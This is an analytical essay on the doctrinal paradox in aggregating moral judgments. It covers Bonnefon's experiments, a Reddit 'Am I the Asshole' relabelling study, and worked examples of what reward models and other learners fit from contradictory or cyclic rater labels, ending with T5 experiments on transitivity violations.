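In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position, which calls for someone young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. Participants said whether they would rather the administrators voted on each criterion or took one vote on the whole profile.

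Each participant read one of four versions. In some, many people wanted the position, and in others nobody did. The second criterion was either being trilingual or having strong team management experience, which young people are less likely to have.

| Second criterion | Position | Participants | Preferred a vote on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilingual | Unwanted | 290 | 35% |
| Management experience | Unwanted | 293 | 42% |
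| Trilingual | Coveted | 253 | 50% |
| Management experience | Coveted | 256 | 52% |

These percentages do not include people who had no preference, so only some of the remaining 65% in the first row favoured a single vote. Voting on each criterion gives the employee the position, and more people supported this method when the position was a good one. Bonnefon interprets this as leniency. Support was also somewhat higher when the two criteria rarely went together, perhaps because people doubted that the administrators would find anyone who clearly met both.

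Participants' views about simplicity mattered much more than either change to the story. The effect size was 0.16 for simplicity, 0.015 for the attractiveness of the position and 0.005 for the choice of criterion. On average, people found the single vote simpler, and those who did were more likely to prefer it.

In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) then asked whether the same person would switch procedures. He showed 260 people the verdicts of seven experts on whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated. Again, four experts voted for each quality and two voted for both. After two unrelated tasks, participants saw the same table of votes with "competent" and "motivated" changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In the first version, 61% followed the majority on each question and concluded that the employee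 was competent and motivated. In the second, 45% did so and concluded that he was incompetent and unmotivated. At least 16% of participants must therefore have changed procedure.

Another 244 people took part in an "or" version, where three of the seven experts accepted each description and five accepted at least one. The overall vote therefore supports the "or" description, while the separate votes reject both of its parts. When the overall vote described the employee as "competent or motivated", 57% of people followed it, but only 44% did when it described him as "incompetent or unmotivated", so people leaned towards whichever procedure was kinder to him.

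This need not be irrational. The two tables record different opinions, because four experts who think a man competent disagree with four who think him incompetent. Bonnefon suggests that people may worry more about wrongly denying someone credit than about wrongly giving it, and more about wrongly blaming someone than about wrongly sparing him. As in the doctor's case, separate votes in the "and" version miss fewer true descriptions than an overall vote but accept more false ones. In the "or" version, the reverse is true. The participants' choices fit this pattern, although Bonnefon leaves open whether they chose deliberately or reacted to the wording. All of them saw the positive version first, so he could not completely rule out an effect of order.

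None of these stories involves a moral verdict. If people were as lenient with the doctor, they would tend to prefer a single vote on whether he did wrong, which clears him. If an act were wrong exactly when it broke a promise or hurt someone, they would tend to prefer a separate vote on each condition. Someone who builds a dataset and chooses the voting procedure after seeing the votes could therefore bias the labels towards acquittal without noticing.

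Some people may not understand the choice between procedures. In his review *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, Bonnefon (2011) reports that many participants in his pilot studies seemed unable to apply the premise-based procedure correctly. He also cites two older jury studies that support it. In one, juries that first tried to agree on the facts worked more carefully and were more satisfied than juries that started with the verdict. In the other, mock juries that deliberated this way were happier with their decisions, including members who disagreed with the result.

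Bonnefon built a conflict into every table of votes, so his experiments show how people respond to the paradox but not how often they would encounter it.

### Six hundred disputes from Reddit

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) uses verdicts that people volunteered on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum is also a major source for Scruples, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. Commenters answer with one of four standard verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, no one is at fault, or everyone is. After 18 hours, a bot makes the verdict of the most upvoted comment official.

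Munir and colleagues selected 600 posts that had at least 50 comments and sharply divided opinion, and judged them again in three steps.

1. GPT-5.1, a language model, coded each comment on whether the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also scored the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities: justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias.
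2. A program called Z3 combined the codes. A comment's weight on harm and intent was its justification score plus its deliberation score, multiplied by its score for freedom from bias. Its weight on empathy and apology used ethical principle and fairness instead. Z3 then searched for the answers to the four questions that contradicted the least total weight.
3. A fixed table turned the four answers into a verdict.

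| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Poster not at fault |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Poster at fault |
| Yes | No | At least one | No one at fault |
| Yes | No | Neither | Everyone at fault |

The result differed from Reddit's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%. Most of the changes were from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues present this as evidence that their method finds a more coherent answer than majority voting. The second step does not support reading the 62% as a measure of how often majority moral verdicts break down.

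Z3 can handle hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it may break for a penalty. Munir and colleagues used only soft constraints, each concerning a single question. The total penalty is therefore the sum of four separate penalties, and the answer on harm does not restrict the answer on intent. The solver minimizes the total by choosing the side with more weight on each question. Suppose one comment with weight 40 says the poster caused harm, and two with weights 20 and 12 say she did not. Answering "yes" incurs a penalty of 32 and answering "no" a penalty of 40, so the solver returns "yes". A weighted majority vote thus decides each premise and the table then supplies the conclusion, which makes the method a weighted form of the premise-based procedure.

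One of the paper's examples unintentionally illustrates the same point. In it, one expert comment with weight 50 opposes ten troll comments with weight 5 each. The solver is supposed to side with the expert, but the troll comments' weights also add up to 50, so the two sides would tie.

No rule links the four questions inside the solver, so no combination of answers counts as inconsistent and the solver has nothing to repair. It also doesn't use the commenters' own verdicts. If Munir and colleagues had included those verdicts as soft constraints and the table as a hard one, the solver would have had a conflict to resolve and would have found a weighted version of the closest consistent set.

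The paradox could still account for some of the changes. Suppose three comments have equal weight. One says the poster did harm on purpose, another says she did harm by accident but showed empathy, and the third says she meant harm but did none. According to the table, only the first comment leads to a verdict that she is at fault. But two comments say she did harm and two say she meant to, so the method's verdict is that she is at fault. The 62% doesn't show how many of the 372 changes arose this way, because the method differs from Reddit's in several other ways.

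Munir and colleagues use "majority label" to mean the verdict of the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes). They did not get this label by counting all the commenters' verdicts, so the top comment may express a minority verdict.

Weighting alone can also reverse a vote on a single question, where no discursive dilemma is possible. In the paper's example of a changed verdict, the poster called an autistic person a "creep" and slammed a door. Many comments excused this, but several better-argued ones did not, and their greater weight decided the result.

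The table can also change the verdict. A commenter may think that a poster deliberately hurt her sister's feelings but had every right to, and so was not at fault. If the language model codes this as harm and intent, the verdict in the table is that the poster is at fault. Munir and colleagues say that the first row concerns *unjustified* harm, but the table has no separate column for justification. They also concede that their method examines only the poster's conduct, although "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault" are verdicts about both sides.

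Coding errors add to the differences. Reviewers checked 400 coded comments and accepted 81%. In another 7%, the model had wrongly attributed conduct to the poster. If a comment condemns the sister and the model records the sister's harmful act as the poster's, a vote for the poster becomes evidence against the poster. The codes also have no value for "not mentioned", so a comment that never mentions an apology must be coded as saying either that there was one or that there wasn't.

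Finally, the choice of posts makes changes more likely. If commenters used only "at fault" and "not at fault", a post qualified only when the smaller camp had at least about 32% of the comments. When opinion is that evenly divided, a modest change of method can reverse many results. Two methods that each picked one of those verdicts by coin toss would disagree on about half the posts. The 62% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary disputes, where most commenters agree.

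Munir and colleagues also compared the method's verdicts with human judgment on 50 of the disputed posts and found agreement on 43 (86%). If the method changed 62% of Reddit's verdicts in this sample too, it changed 31 and kept 19. Even if the reviewers agreed with all 19 unchanged verdicts, they must also have agreed with at least 24 of the 31 changed ones. This is some evidence that the method matches considered opinion better than the top comment does.

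The sample is small, however, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The paper says in one place that three independent reviewers took part and in another that each post had a single review, and it does not report how often reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers did not see Reddit's verdict or the solver's answers to the four questions, but the paper does not say whether they saw the solver's final verdict. Munir and colleagues treat the 86% as a check that the results are not peculiar to their method, and they don't claim that the reviewers were right.

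The same material could support a closer test of the paradox, because Munir and colleagues extracted each comment's verdict as well as its codes. The test would ignore the weights and upvotes and compare the commenters' majority verdict with the verdict the table gives when a simple majority settles each of the four questions. It should include only comments whose verdict matches the one the table gives for their own codes. When a comment's verdict doesn't match, the commenter may have been inconsistent or applied a different rule, or the model may have misread the comment.

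## What a learner fits when trained on such labels

Datasets of moral verdicts usually exist to train models. What a trained model represents depends on which votes its developer keeps and what kinds of output the model can produce.

A learner here is a program with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to lower a penalty for mismatches between the program's outputs and the labels. The best fit is the set of outputs with the lowest possible penalty. The doctor's case is small enough to work out the best fit by hand for six training set-ups.

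| Training set-up | Best fit in the doctor's case | What the outputs represent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, a free output for each question | Yes, yes, no | A separate verdict on each question |
| Every rater's votes, a free output for each question | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | The spread of opinion among the raters |
| Votes from different raters on each question | Whatever each panel's vote share is | The spread of opinion in several panels, which may not fit together |
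| Majority labels, consistent answers only | Any of the three raters' judgment sets | A compromise that gives up one label |
| Comparisons, one score for each option | Equal scores, if the majorities form a symmetric cycle | A compromise that may match no rater |
| An average of models fitted to each rater | Depends on how strongly each rater feels | A compromise that may match no rater |

A real model has limited data and limited flexibility, so it may end up some way from these results.

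### Majority labels

Suppose the developer keeps only the majority labels, which are yes for p (the patient had a right to know), yes for q (the doctor had no stronger duty) and no for r (the doctor did wrong). The learner gives each question a probability of "yes" and can change any one probability without affecting the others.

A common penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the label. The penalty is zero if the learner was certain of the label, 0.69 if it gave the label a 50% chance, and very large if it was nearly certain of the opposite. If the three outputs are a, b and c, the total penalty is

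−ln a − ln b − ln(1 − c).

Each term contains only one output, so training can lower each term separately. The total approaches zero as a and b approach 1 and c approaches 0, so the learner fits the labels best by reproducing their contradiction.

The developer would not notice the contradiction from the learner's accuracy, which is 100%. A learner with consistent answers would look worse, because it could match at most two of the three labels. Adding more cases with the same pattern of labels doesn't help, since a sufficiently flexible learner will reproduce the contradiction in every one. Someone has to check whether the learner's answers to connected questions are consistent with each other.

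### Individual votes

The developer could instead keep every rater's vote as a separate training example. If a fraction s of the raters answer "yes" and the learner's output is x, the average log loss is

−s ln x − (1 − s) ln(1 − x).

The slope of this expression is −s/x + (1 − s)/(1 − x), which is negative when x is below s, zero when x equals s, and positive when x is above s. The best output is therefore the vote share, which in the doctor's case is 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

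This result depends on the penalty. Squared error also leads to the vote share, but absolute error does not. With absolute error, the penalty is 1 − x for a "yes" vote and x for a "no" vote, so the average penalty is s − (2s − 1)x. When s is above one half, this is lowest at x = 1. A learner trained with this penalty will therefore reproduce the contradictory majority labels, even if its developer kept all the votes.

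The vote shares themselves are always probabilistically coherent if every rater is consistent and answers every question. The proof treats the vote shares as an average of consistent answers:

1. Each rater's judgment set is consistent and complete, so there is a possible situation in which the propositions he accepts are true and the others on the agenda are false.
2. Pick a rater at random and suppose that the situation matching his judgment set is the real one. This gives every possible situation a probability, namely the fraction of raters whose judgment sets match it.
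3. The probability that a given proposition is true is then the fraction of raters who accept it, which is its vote share.
4. All the vote shares are therefore probabilities taken from a single distribution over possible situations, so they obey the laws of probability.

The doctor's case allows four situations, written as (p, q, r) with 1 for true and 0 for false: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Three numbers are a weighted average of these exactly when r is at least 0, at least p + q − 1, and no greater than either p or q. The vote shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 meet these conditions, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The contradiction arises only when each share is rounded to 0 or 1, which gives 1, 1 and 0, although r must be at least 1 when p and q are both 1.

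A developer can also bring the contradiction back without a cutoff, by having the model sample its answer to each question separately. If it says "yes" with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, its three answers break the connecting rule 48% of the time (13/27). A model could avoid this by sampling a whole judgment set at once, but to learn which answers go together, it would need training data that keep each rater's answers together.

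In the doctor's case, the shares are enough to work out how many raters hold each judgment set, but this is not true of every agenda. In the earlier example about lying, suppose half the raters accept each of "all lies are wrong", "this was a lie" and "this was wrong". Half may have answered yes to all three and half no to all three, or half may have answered yes, no, yes and the other half no, yes, no. Pairwise comparisons have the same limitation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that such comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

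### Different raters for each question

The coherence proof applies only if the same raters answer all the questions. Suppose one panel votes on p, another on q and a third on r, and the vote shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. In a single group, at least 80% would have to accept both premises, and therefore r, so a share of 0.5 for r is incoherent. This can happen even though each rater answered only one question and could hardly have contradicted himself.

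A learner with a separate, unconstrained output for each question will still fit 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. No single group of consistent raters could produce all three shares, so the outputs violate the laws of probability even before thresholding at one half.

Chance can produce a gap this large only in small panels. If at least 80% of the population would accept r, a random panel of ten would give five or fewer "yes" votes at most 3% of the time. But smaller gaps are common when the population's shares are at the limit of what coherence allows, such as 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Random panels will then give incoherent shares about half the time, and even with a hundred raters on each question, the sum will typically be off by several percentage points.

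Larger panels reduce this kind of error, but they do not help if the panels come from different populations, for example if patients judge whether there was a right to know and doctors judge whether the silence was wrong. The learner then represents patients' opinions on one question and doctors' opinions on the other, and nothing in its outputs shows that the group has changed.

### Learners that cannot contradict themselves

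A developer can build the connecting rule into the learner, for example by having it answer only p and q and computing r from those answers. If the majority labels in the training data break that rule, the learner cannot match all of them.

| Learner's answers | Majority labels it misses |
|---|---|
| p, q, r | "The doctor did nothing wrong" |
| p, not-q, not-r | "No stronger duty" |
| not-p, q, not-r | "A right to know" |
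| not-p, not-q, not-r | Both premises |

If every error counts equally, the first three rows are equally good. They are the three raters' judgment sets, which also tied when the group looked for the closest consistent set. Some feature of the training process, such as the learner's starting point, will have to break the tie.

The questions may not appear equally often. If the dataset contains the verdict on the doctor five times, the right to know three times and the stronger duty twice, then contradicting these labels adds 5, 3 and 2 errors respectively. The learner therefore contradicts "no stronger duty" and predicts that the doctor had a stronger duty to stay silent. Weighting the errors has the same effect as repeating the questions. A developer who counts errors on overall verdicts double, perhaps because those verdicts matter most to users, has also decided that the learner should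 contradict the label on one of the grounds.

A learner that gives coherent probabilities instead of definite answers can spread the error across the labels. Coherence requires c to be at least a + b − 1, so the learner's probabilities for the three majority labels (a, b and 1 − c) can add up to at most 2. The log loss is lowest when their product is highest, and three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the highest product when they are equal. Each label therefore gets a probability of 2/3, so a and b are 2/3 and c is 1/3.

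These happen to be the vote shares of the original three raters, but the learner never received those shares. The panel of a hundred in which 48 accept everything, 26 only p and 26 only q has the same majority labels, so the learner would again give 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, although the true shares are 74%, 74% and 48%. The learner's numbers depend on the structure of the contradiction and on how often each question appears. If the verdict on the doctor appears twice as often as each premise, the best coherent fit gives each premise a probability of 1/2 and gives the claim that the doctor did wrong a probability of 0.

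With complete individual votes, the vote shares are already coherent, so a learner required to give coherent outputs can still fit them exactly. Shares from separate panels may be incoherent, and the requirement then forces some error. For shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the coherent outputs with the lowest squared error are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, none of which matches any panel's vote share.

Some ways of building in the rule also add assumptions. A learner that multiplies the probabilities of the two premises to get the probability of r treats views on the premises as independent, but in the doctor's case the raters who reject one premise all accept the other. When trained on every rater's votes, this learner cannot match all three shares, because 2/3 × 2/3 is 0.44 and the share accepting r is 0.33. Its best fit under log loss is about 0.63 for each premise and 0.40 for r. These outputs are coherent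 but differ from the raters' shares on every question.

### One score for each option

Developers of language models often ask raters to compare two responses instead of judging one. They then train a reward model, a learner that gives each response a single score, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Conitzer and colleagues note that this method assumes the raters' preferences reflect a true reward plus noise, and that with diverse raters it becomes a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

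Suppose the raters rank three things that the doctor could have done.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Tell her today | Tell her family first | Say nothing |
| Rater 2 | Tell her family first | Say nothing | Tell her today |
| Rater 3 | Say nothing | Tell her today | Tell her family first |

Majorities of two to one prefer telling her today to telling her family first, telling her family first to saying nothing, and saying nothing to telling her today, which forms a Condorcet cycle. The vote shares are still coherent, but a single score for each option cannot represent them.

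The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to connect scores with votes. It gives the probability that one option beats another as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first option's score minus the second's. A probability of 2/3 requires d to be ln 2, or about 0.69. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through the same symmetric cycle. Each of the three differences would have to be ln 2, so they would add up to 3 ln 2. But the differences around any cycle add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

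The best fit gives all three options the same score. The log loss for each pair is a convex function of the difference between the two scores, and the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so the average loss is lowest when each difference is zero. The learner then predicts that each option has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. It would fit the same scores if every rater were indifferent between the options, although no rater here is indifferent between any two of them.

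Equal scores also mean that the raters' votes have no influence on which option the final model recommends. The usual training objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. If the scores are equal, no departure increases the reward, so the best policy keeps whatever preference among the options the model had before. In a real dataset, the scores will differ slightly by chance, and if the penalty is very weak, training will favour one option almost exclusively because of that difference.

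Other ways of turning votes into scores do not solve the problem. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that an option score higher than another whenever a majority prefers it. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if the majorities form no cycle. Each option in a cycle would have to score higher than the next, so the first would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, the majorities rank the options, and the scores can follow that ranking.

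Liu and colleagues also prove that, with any fixed number of raters from three upwards, a cycle among some of the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. In a simple version of the argument, three raters are equally likely to hold any ranking, so any three options have a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle. With 300 options divided into 100 separate trios, the probability that none of the trios forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The theorem also covers options that are not equally popular, as long as their weights in a model of random ranking stay within fixed limits.

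This is weaker evidence about moral verdicts than it may seem. A doctor with a sick patient does not have 300 substantially different options, and people's rankings of those options are unlikely to be as random as the theorem assumes. A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three of four responses form a cycle, but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them. A score can't reproduce every majority preference in this example, but it can put the fourth response first.

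What a learner fits also depends on how it describes the options. A reward model scores a response from its features, so it must give two responses with identical features the same score. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts, one from differences that its features leave out and one from preferences that no score could fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles and so increase the second. For example, if the features record only whether the patient hears the news today, telling her family first and saying nothing become the same option, and the cycle no longer appears.

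On synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest with a moderate amount of detail. This must depend partly on how the models were built or trained, and not only on cycles, because a learner that can ignore the added detail could always fit the votes as well as before.

A learner can represent a cycle if it scores pairs of options instead of single ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a preference model that gives each response a list of numbers and combines two lists to predict which response wins. One can picture the doctor's three options spaced evenly around a clock face, each beating the next one clockwise. Such a learner can fit all three vote shares, but the fit doesn't determine what the doctor should have done.

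Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Liu and colleagues analyse, sets up a game between two copies of a model, each trying to produce the response that raters would prefer to the other's. In the doctor's symmetric cycle, the solution is to recommend each option a third of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who rank it first. But if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the solution is to recommend that option every time, even if the majority is only 51%. The method therefore does not, in general, represent the spread of opinion.

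### Scores that overrule a majority

A reward model can rank two options against the majority preference even when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an option to another, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a learner that can give any option any score.

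If we ignore a small penalty on extreme scores, the log loss is lowest when each option's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so options with more wins must have higher scores. In the symmetric cycle, every option wins half its comparisons on average, so their scores are again equal.

Now suppose 60% of raters rank the options, from best to worst, as telling the patient today, telling her family and saying nothing. The other 40% rank them as telling her family, saying nothing and telling the patient today.

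| Option | Preferred to the other two by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her today | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Tell her family first | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Say nothing | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Most raters prefer telling her today to either alternative, but telling her family first gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to saying nothing. The fitted scores imply a 42% chance that a rater prefers telling her today to telling her family first, although 60% of the raters did. Without the comparisons to saying nothing, telling her today would score higher than telling her family first.

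If the developer recorded only the majority's choice in each pair, the labels would instead put telling her today first, telling her family second and saying nothing last, and a reward model could fit every label. Keeping individual votes avoids a contradiction in the doctor's original three questions, but in this example it makes the learner rank the majority's favourite second.

Defenders of the Borda count might call this reasonable, because telling her family first is nobody's worst option. But the majority would have a reason to answer dishonestly. If the 60% claimed to prefer saying nothing to telling her family first, the averages would become 60%, 40% and 50%, and their favourite would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning inherits this well-known weakness of the Borda count.

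Some researchers propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range would show that people disagree about an option, which equal scores conceal. Others keep single scores and change how the learner fits them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that violates majority preferences less often than the standard fit, including on data with Condorcet cycles. The method cannot remove every violation when there is a cycle, because no set of scores agrees with every majority in it.

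### Averaging models of the raters

All the learners so far combine the raters' answers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, instead fit a separate model to each person and then combine the models. They used about 18 million choices made by about 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where people choose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail.

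Each person's model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children involved or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. An outcome's score is calculated by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The system averages everyone's weights into a single list and chooses the outcome with the highest score under those averages. Since each outcome has one score, the choices cannot form a cycle, and removing an outcome the system did not choose never changes its decision.

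We can apply the same step to the doctor's case by giving each rater a model that assigns each premise a number for how strongly he accepts or rejects it. A positive number means "yes", a negative number means "no", and the connecting rule determines r.

| | Right to know (p) | No stronger duty (q) | Doctor did wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Rater 2 | +1 | −3 | no |
| Rater 3 | −3 | +1 | no |
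| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 | no |

The raters give the same yes-or-no answers as in the original example. The averaged model is consistent, but its verdicts are that the patient had no right to know and that the doctor had a stronger duty to stay silent. No rater accepts both claims, and two of the three reject each one. If the two strong objections were −1 instead of −3, both averages would be +1/3 and the model's verdict would be that the doctor acted wrongly.

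Strength of feeling therefore affects the outcome, and a few comparisons may not reveal it. The Moral Machine data contain about 14 comparisons per person, while each model has 23 weights. With so few comparisons, some set of weights can usually reproduce all of a person's choices, and multiplying those weights by ten would fit the choices even better. The choices therefore do not determine how large the person's weights should be, but larger weights have more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, and they cite later work that improves the models by assuming people's weights come from a common distribution.

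They also prove that the outcome with the highest score would win, or at least tie, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The theorem applies to an imaginary electorate generated by the averaged model, which may not vote as the real one would. They then compared the averaged model's choices with the Borda winners among rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore gives nearly the same results as a vote among the fitted models, but the comparison does not test whether those models represent the people accurately.

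### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model has two groups, and all members of a group have the same weights. They represent each group's weights as a vector of length one, so neither group can gain influence by having larger weights, and they assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction.

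Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population. The gap grows as the groups move further apart. If their arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree about half of all pairs, and a minority of 30% wins about 26% of those disputes. At 150 degrees, it wins about 13%. This minority would win none of the disputes under a majority vote on each pair, so honest averaging is still better for it.

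The results change when people answer strategically. The majority can always report an arrow that makes the average point exactly where it wants, whatever arrow the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group can gain by changing its own. An equilibrium may not exist when the groups' views are almost opposite, but whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute.

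This requires people to know roughly how large each group is and where the average points, and to be able to report any weights they like. Visitors to a website who answer 14 questions about imaginary accidents would struggle to do this. A small panel whose members know one another's views could do it more easily. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related system for distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, where the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff.

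Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average of each weight with its median. This removes the incentive to exaggerate in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. In the doctor's case, the median for each premise is +1, so the verdict is that the doctor did wrong. Premise medians always agree with premise-based voting when the number of raters is odd, because the median is positive exactly when more than half the raters' values are positive.

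Feffer and colleagues also consider drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, and a minority of 30% gets its way 30% of the time. In the doctor's case, he is condemned with probability 1/3, and the verdict always comes with reasons that at least one rater accepts. The objection, which they trace to economists writing in the 1970s, is that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who is not drawn.

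## Contradictions observed in trained models

The best fits in the doctor's case describe an ideal learner, and only experiments can show whether real models come close to them. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) reports an early experiment on small models. All the training texts came from simulated writers, so the researchers knew exactly what each writer believed.

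The simulated authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations. Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of the names as tennis players and the relations as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each author ranked some of the players by height, without ties, and wrote texts containing only claims that followed from that ranking. The texts were often arguments, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 1 is taller than player 9, so player 2 is taller than player 9".

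The same paradox can arise in this language, even though it has no moral vocabulary. "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A" form a minimally inconsistent set of three, as do the comparisons in the cycle among lying, theft and promise-breaking.

Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Depending on the society, the authors agreed on how to rank anywhere from none to three quarters of the players. In half of the societies, authors could state every comparison they believed. In the other half, they could only compare players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking. Each society produced about 100,000 training texts, which Betz and Richardson used to train a separate T5 model for each society. T5 models learn partly by filling in blanks.

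The researchers gave each model two players' names with the relation between them blanked out, and treated the probability it gave to "taller" as its degree of belief that the first player was taller. They compared this probability with the society's vote ratio, in which an author counts as 1 if he can state the claim, 0 if he can state its opposite, and 0.5 if he can state neither.

| Share of authors who could state a view | Mean squared deviation between belief and vote ratio |
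|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 0.010 to 0.024 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.038 to 0.122 |
| Up to one third | 0.055 to 0.162 |
| None | 0.117 to 0.197 |

The ranges cover societies of different sizes and both kinds of author. A mean squared deviation of 0.010 means a typical gap of 0.10 between belief and vote ratio, and 0.024 means a gap of about 0.15. Where most authors expressed a view, the models' beliefs were therefore fairly close to the vote ratios, as the log-loss calculation predicts.

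Where no author could state a view, the vote ratio is 0.5 by definition, so the deviation cannot exceed 0.25. A figure of 0.197 means the models were nearly certain of many answers that no author had given. Some of this certainty may come from sound inference. If authors can compare only nearby players, a model could still work out how two distant players compare from a chain of comparisons between nearby ones.

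Betz and Richardson then tested the models' beliefs on sets of three claims that cannot all be true. Some models violated up to one in five of these transitivity constraints. Models tended to violate more constraints when their societies' vote ratios also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models contradict themselves because they aggregate the authors' judgments one sentence at a time.

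A correlation of 0.54 means that differences between the societies' vote ratios account for about 29% of the variation between models, so other causes could explain most of it. Every society also had at least five authors, so no model was trained on a single author's texts. Such a model would have shown how often transitivity violations occur without aggregation.

### Training on the model's own conclusions

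Betz and Richardson also looked for a way to remove the contradictions. They took the idea from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which people adjust their beliefs to one another until they fit together. Their version repeats four steps 600 times:

1. Make 200 prompts out of claims that the model strongly believes.
2. Have the model continue each prompt in five different ways.
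3. Keep the well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring continuations, and blank out the relation in each.
4. Train the model to fill in those blanks.

This procedure does not identify or penalise contradictions. Yet in models trained on societies with 15 authors, strong disagreement and a limit on which players authors could compare, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. When Betz and Richardson instead gave the models further training on the original texts, there was no comparable improvement.

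Betz and Richardson attribute the effect to how the models write. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.9 that A is taller than B, 0.9 that B is taller than C, but only 0.3 that A is taller than C. If its text begins with the first two claims, the patterns of argument it has learned make "A is taller than C" a likely continuation. Training on that sentence then raises the model's degree of belief in it. Betz and Richardson did find that the models sometimes wrote sentences that received a low degree of belief when the models were queried directly.

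This makes the model's beliefs more consistent, but not necessarily more faithful to the authors. If majorities in the society form a cycle, a model can pass the test only by reversing at least one majority or becoming undecided. Claims early in a text constrain later ones, as in sequential voting, so the model's own texts influence which majority loses, without further input from the authors.

### What the test counts as a violation

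Betz and Richardson test transitivity with a rule from fuzzy logic, a theory in which statements can be true to a degree. They take three claims that cannot all be true and add the model's two lowest degrees of belief in them. If the sum is above 1, the model has violated the constraint.

The laws of probability are less strict. At most two of the three claims can be true together, so their probabilities can add up to as much as 2. Three claims believed to degree 0.6 each add up to 1.8, which is coherent, but the two lowest add up to 1.2, so the test counts a violation. A society of 15 consistent authors can produce exactly these numbers:

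| Ranking, tallest first | Authors |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 |

Nine of the 15 authors think A is taller than B, nine think B is taller than C, and nine think C is taller than A. A model that gives each claim a probability of 0.6 matches these proportions exactly but still fails the test.

A model can also fail the test when the majority verdicts are consistent. If the degrees of belief are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the majority verdicts accept two claims and reject the third, which is possible. All three add up to 1.9, which is coherent, but the two lowest add up to 1.1.

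When every author ranks all three players, there is an exact condition for the vote shares to fail:

- Authors with the ranking A, B, C outnumber those with C, B, A.
- Authors with B, C, A outnumber those with A, C, B.
- Authors with C, A, B outnumber those with B, A, C.

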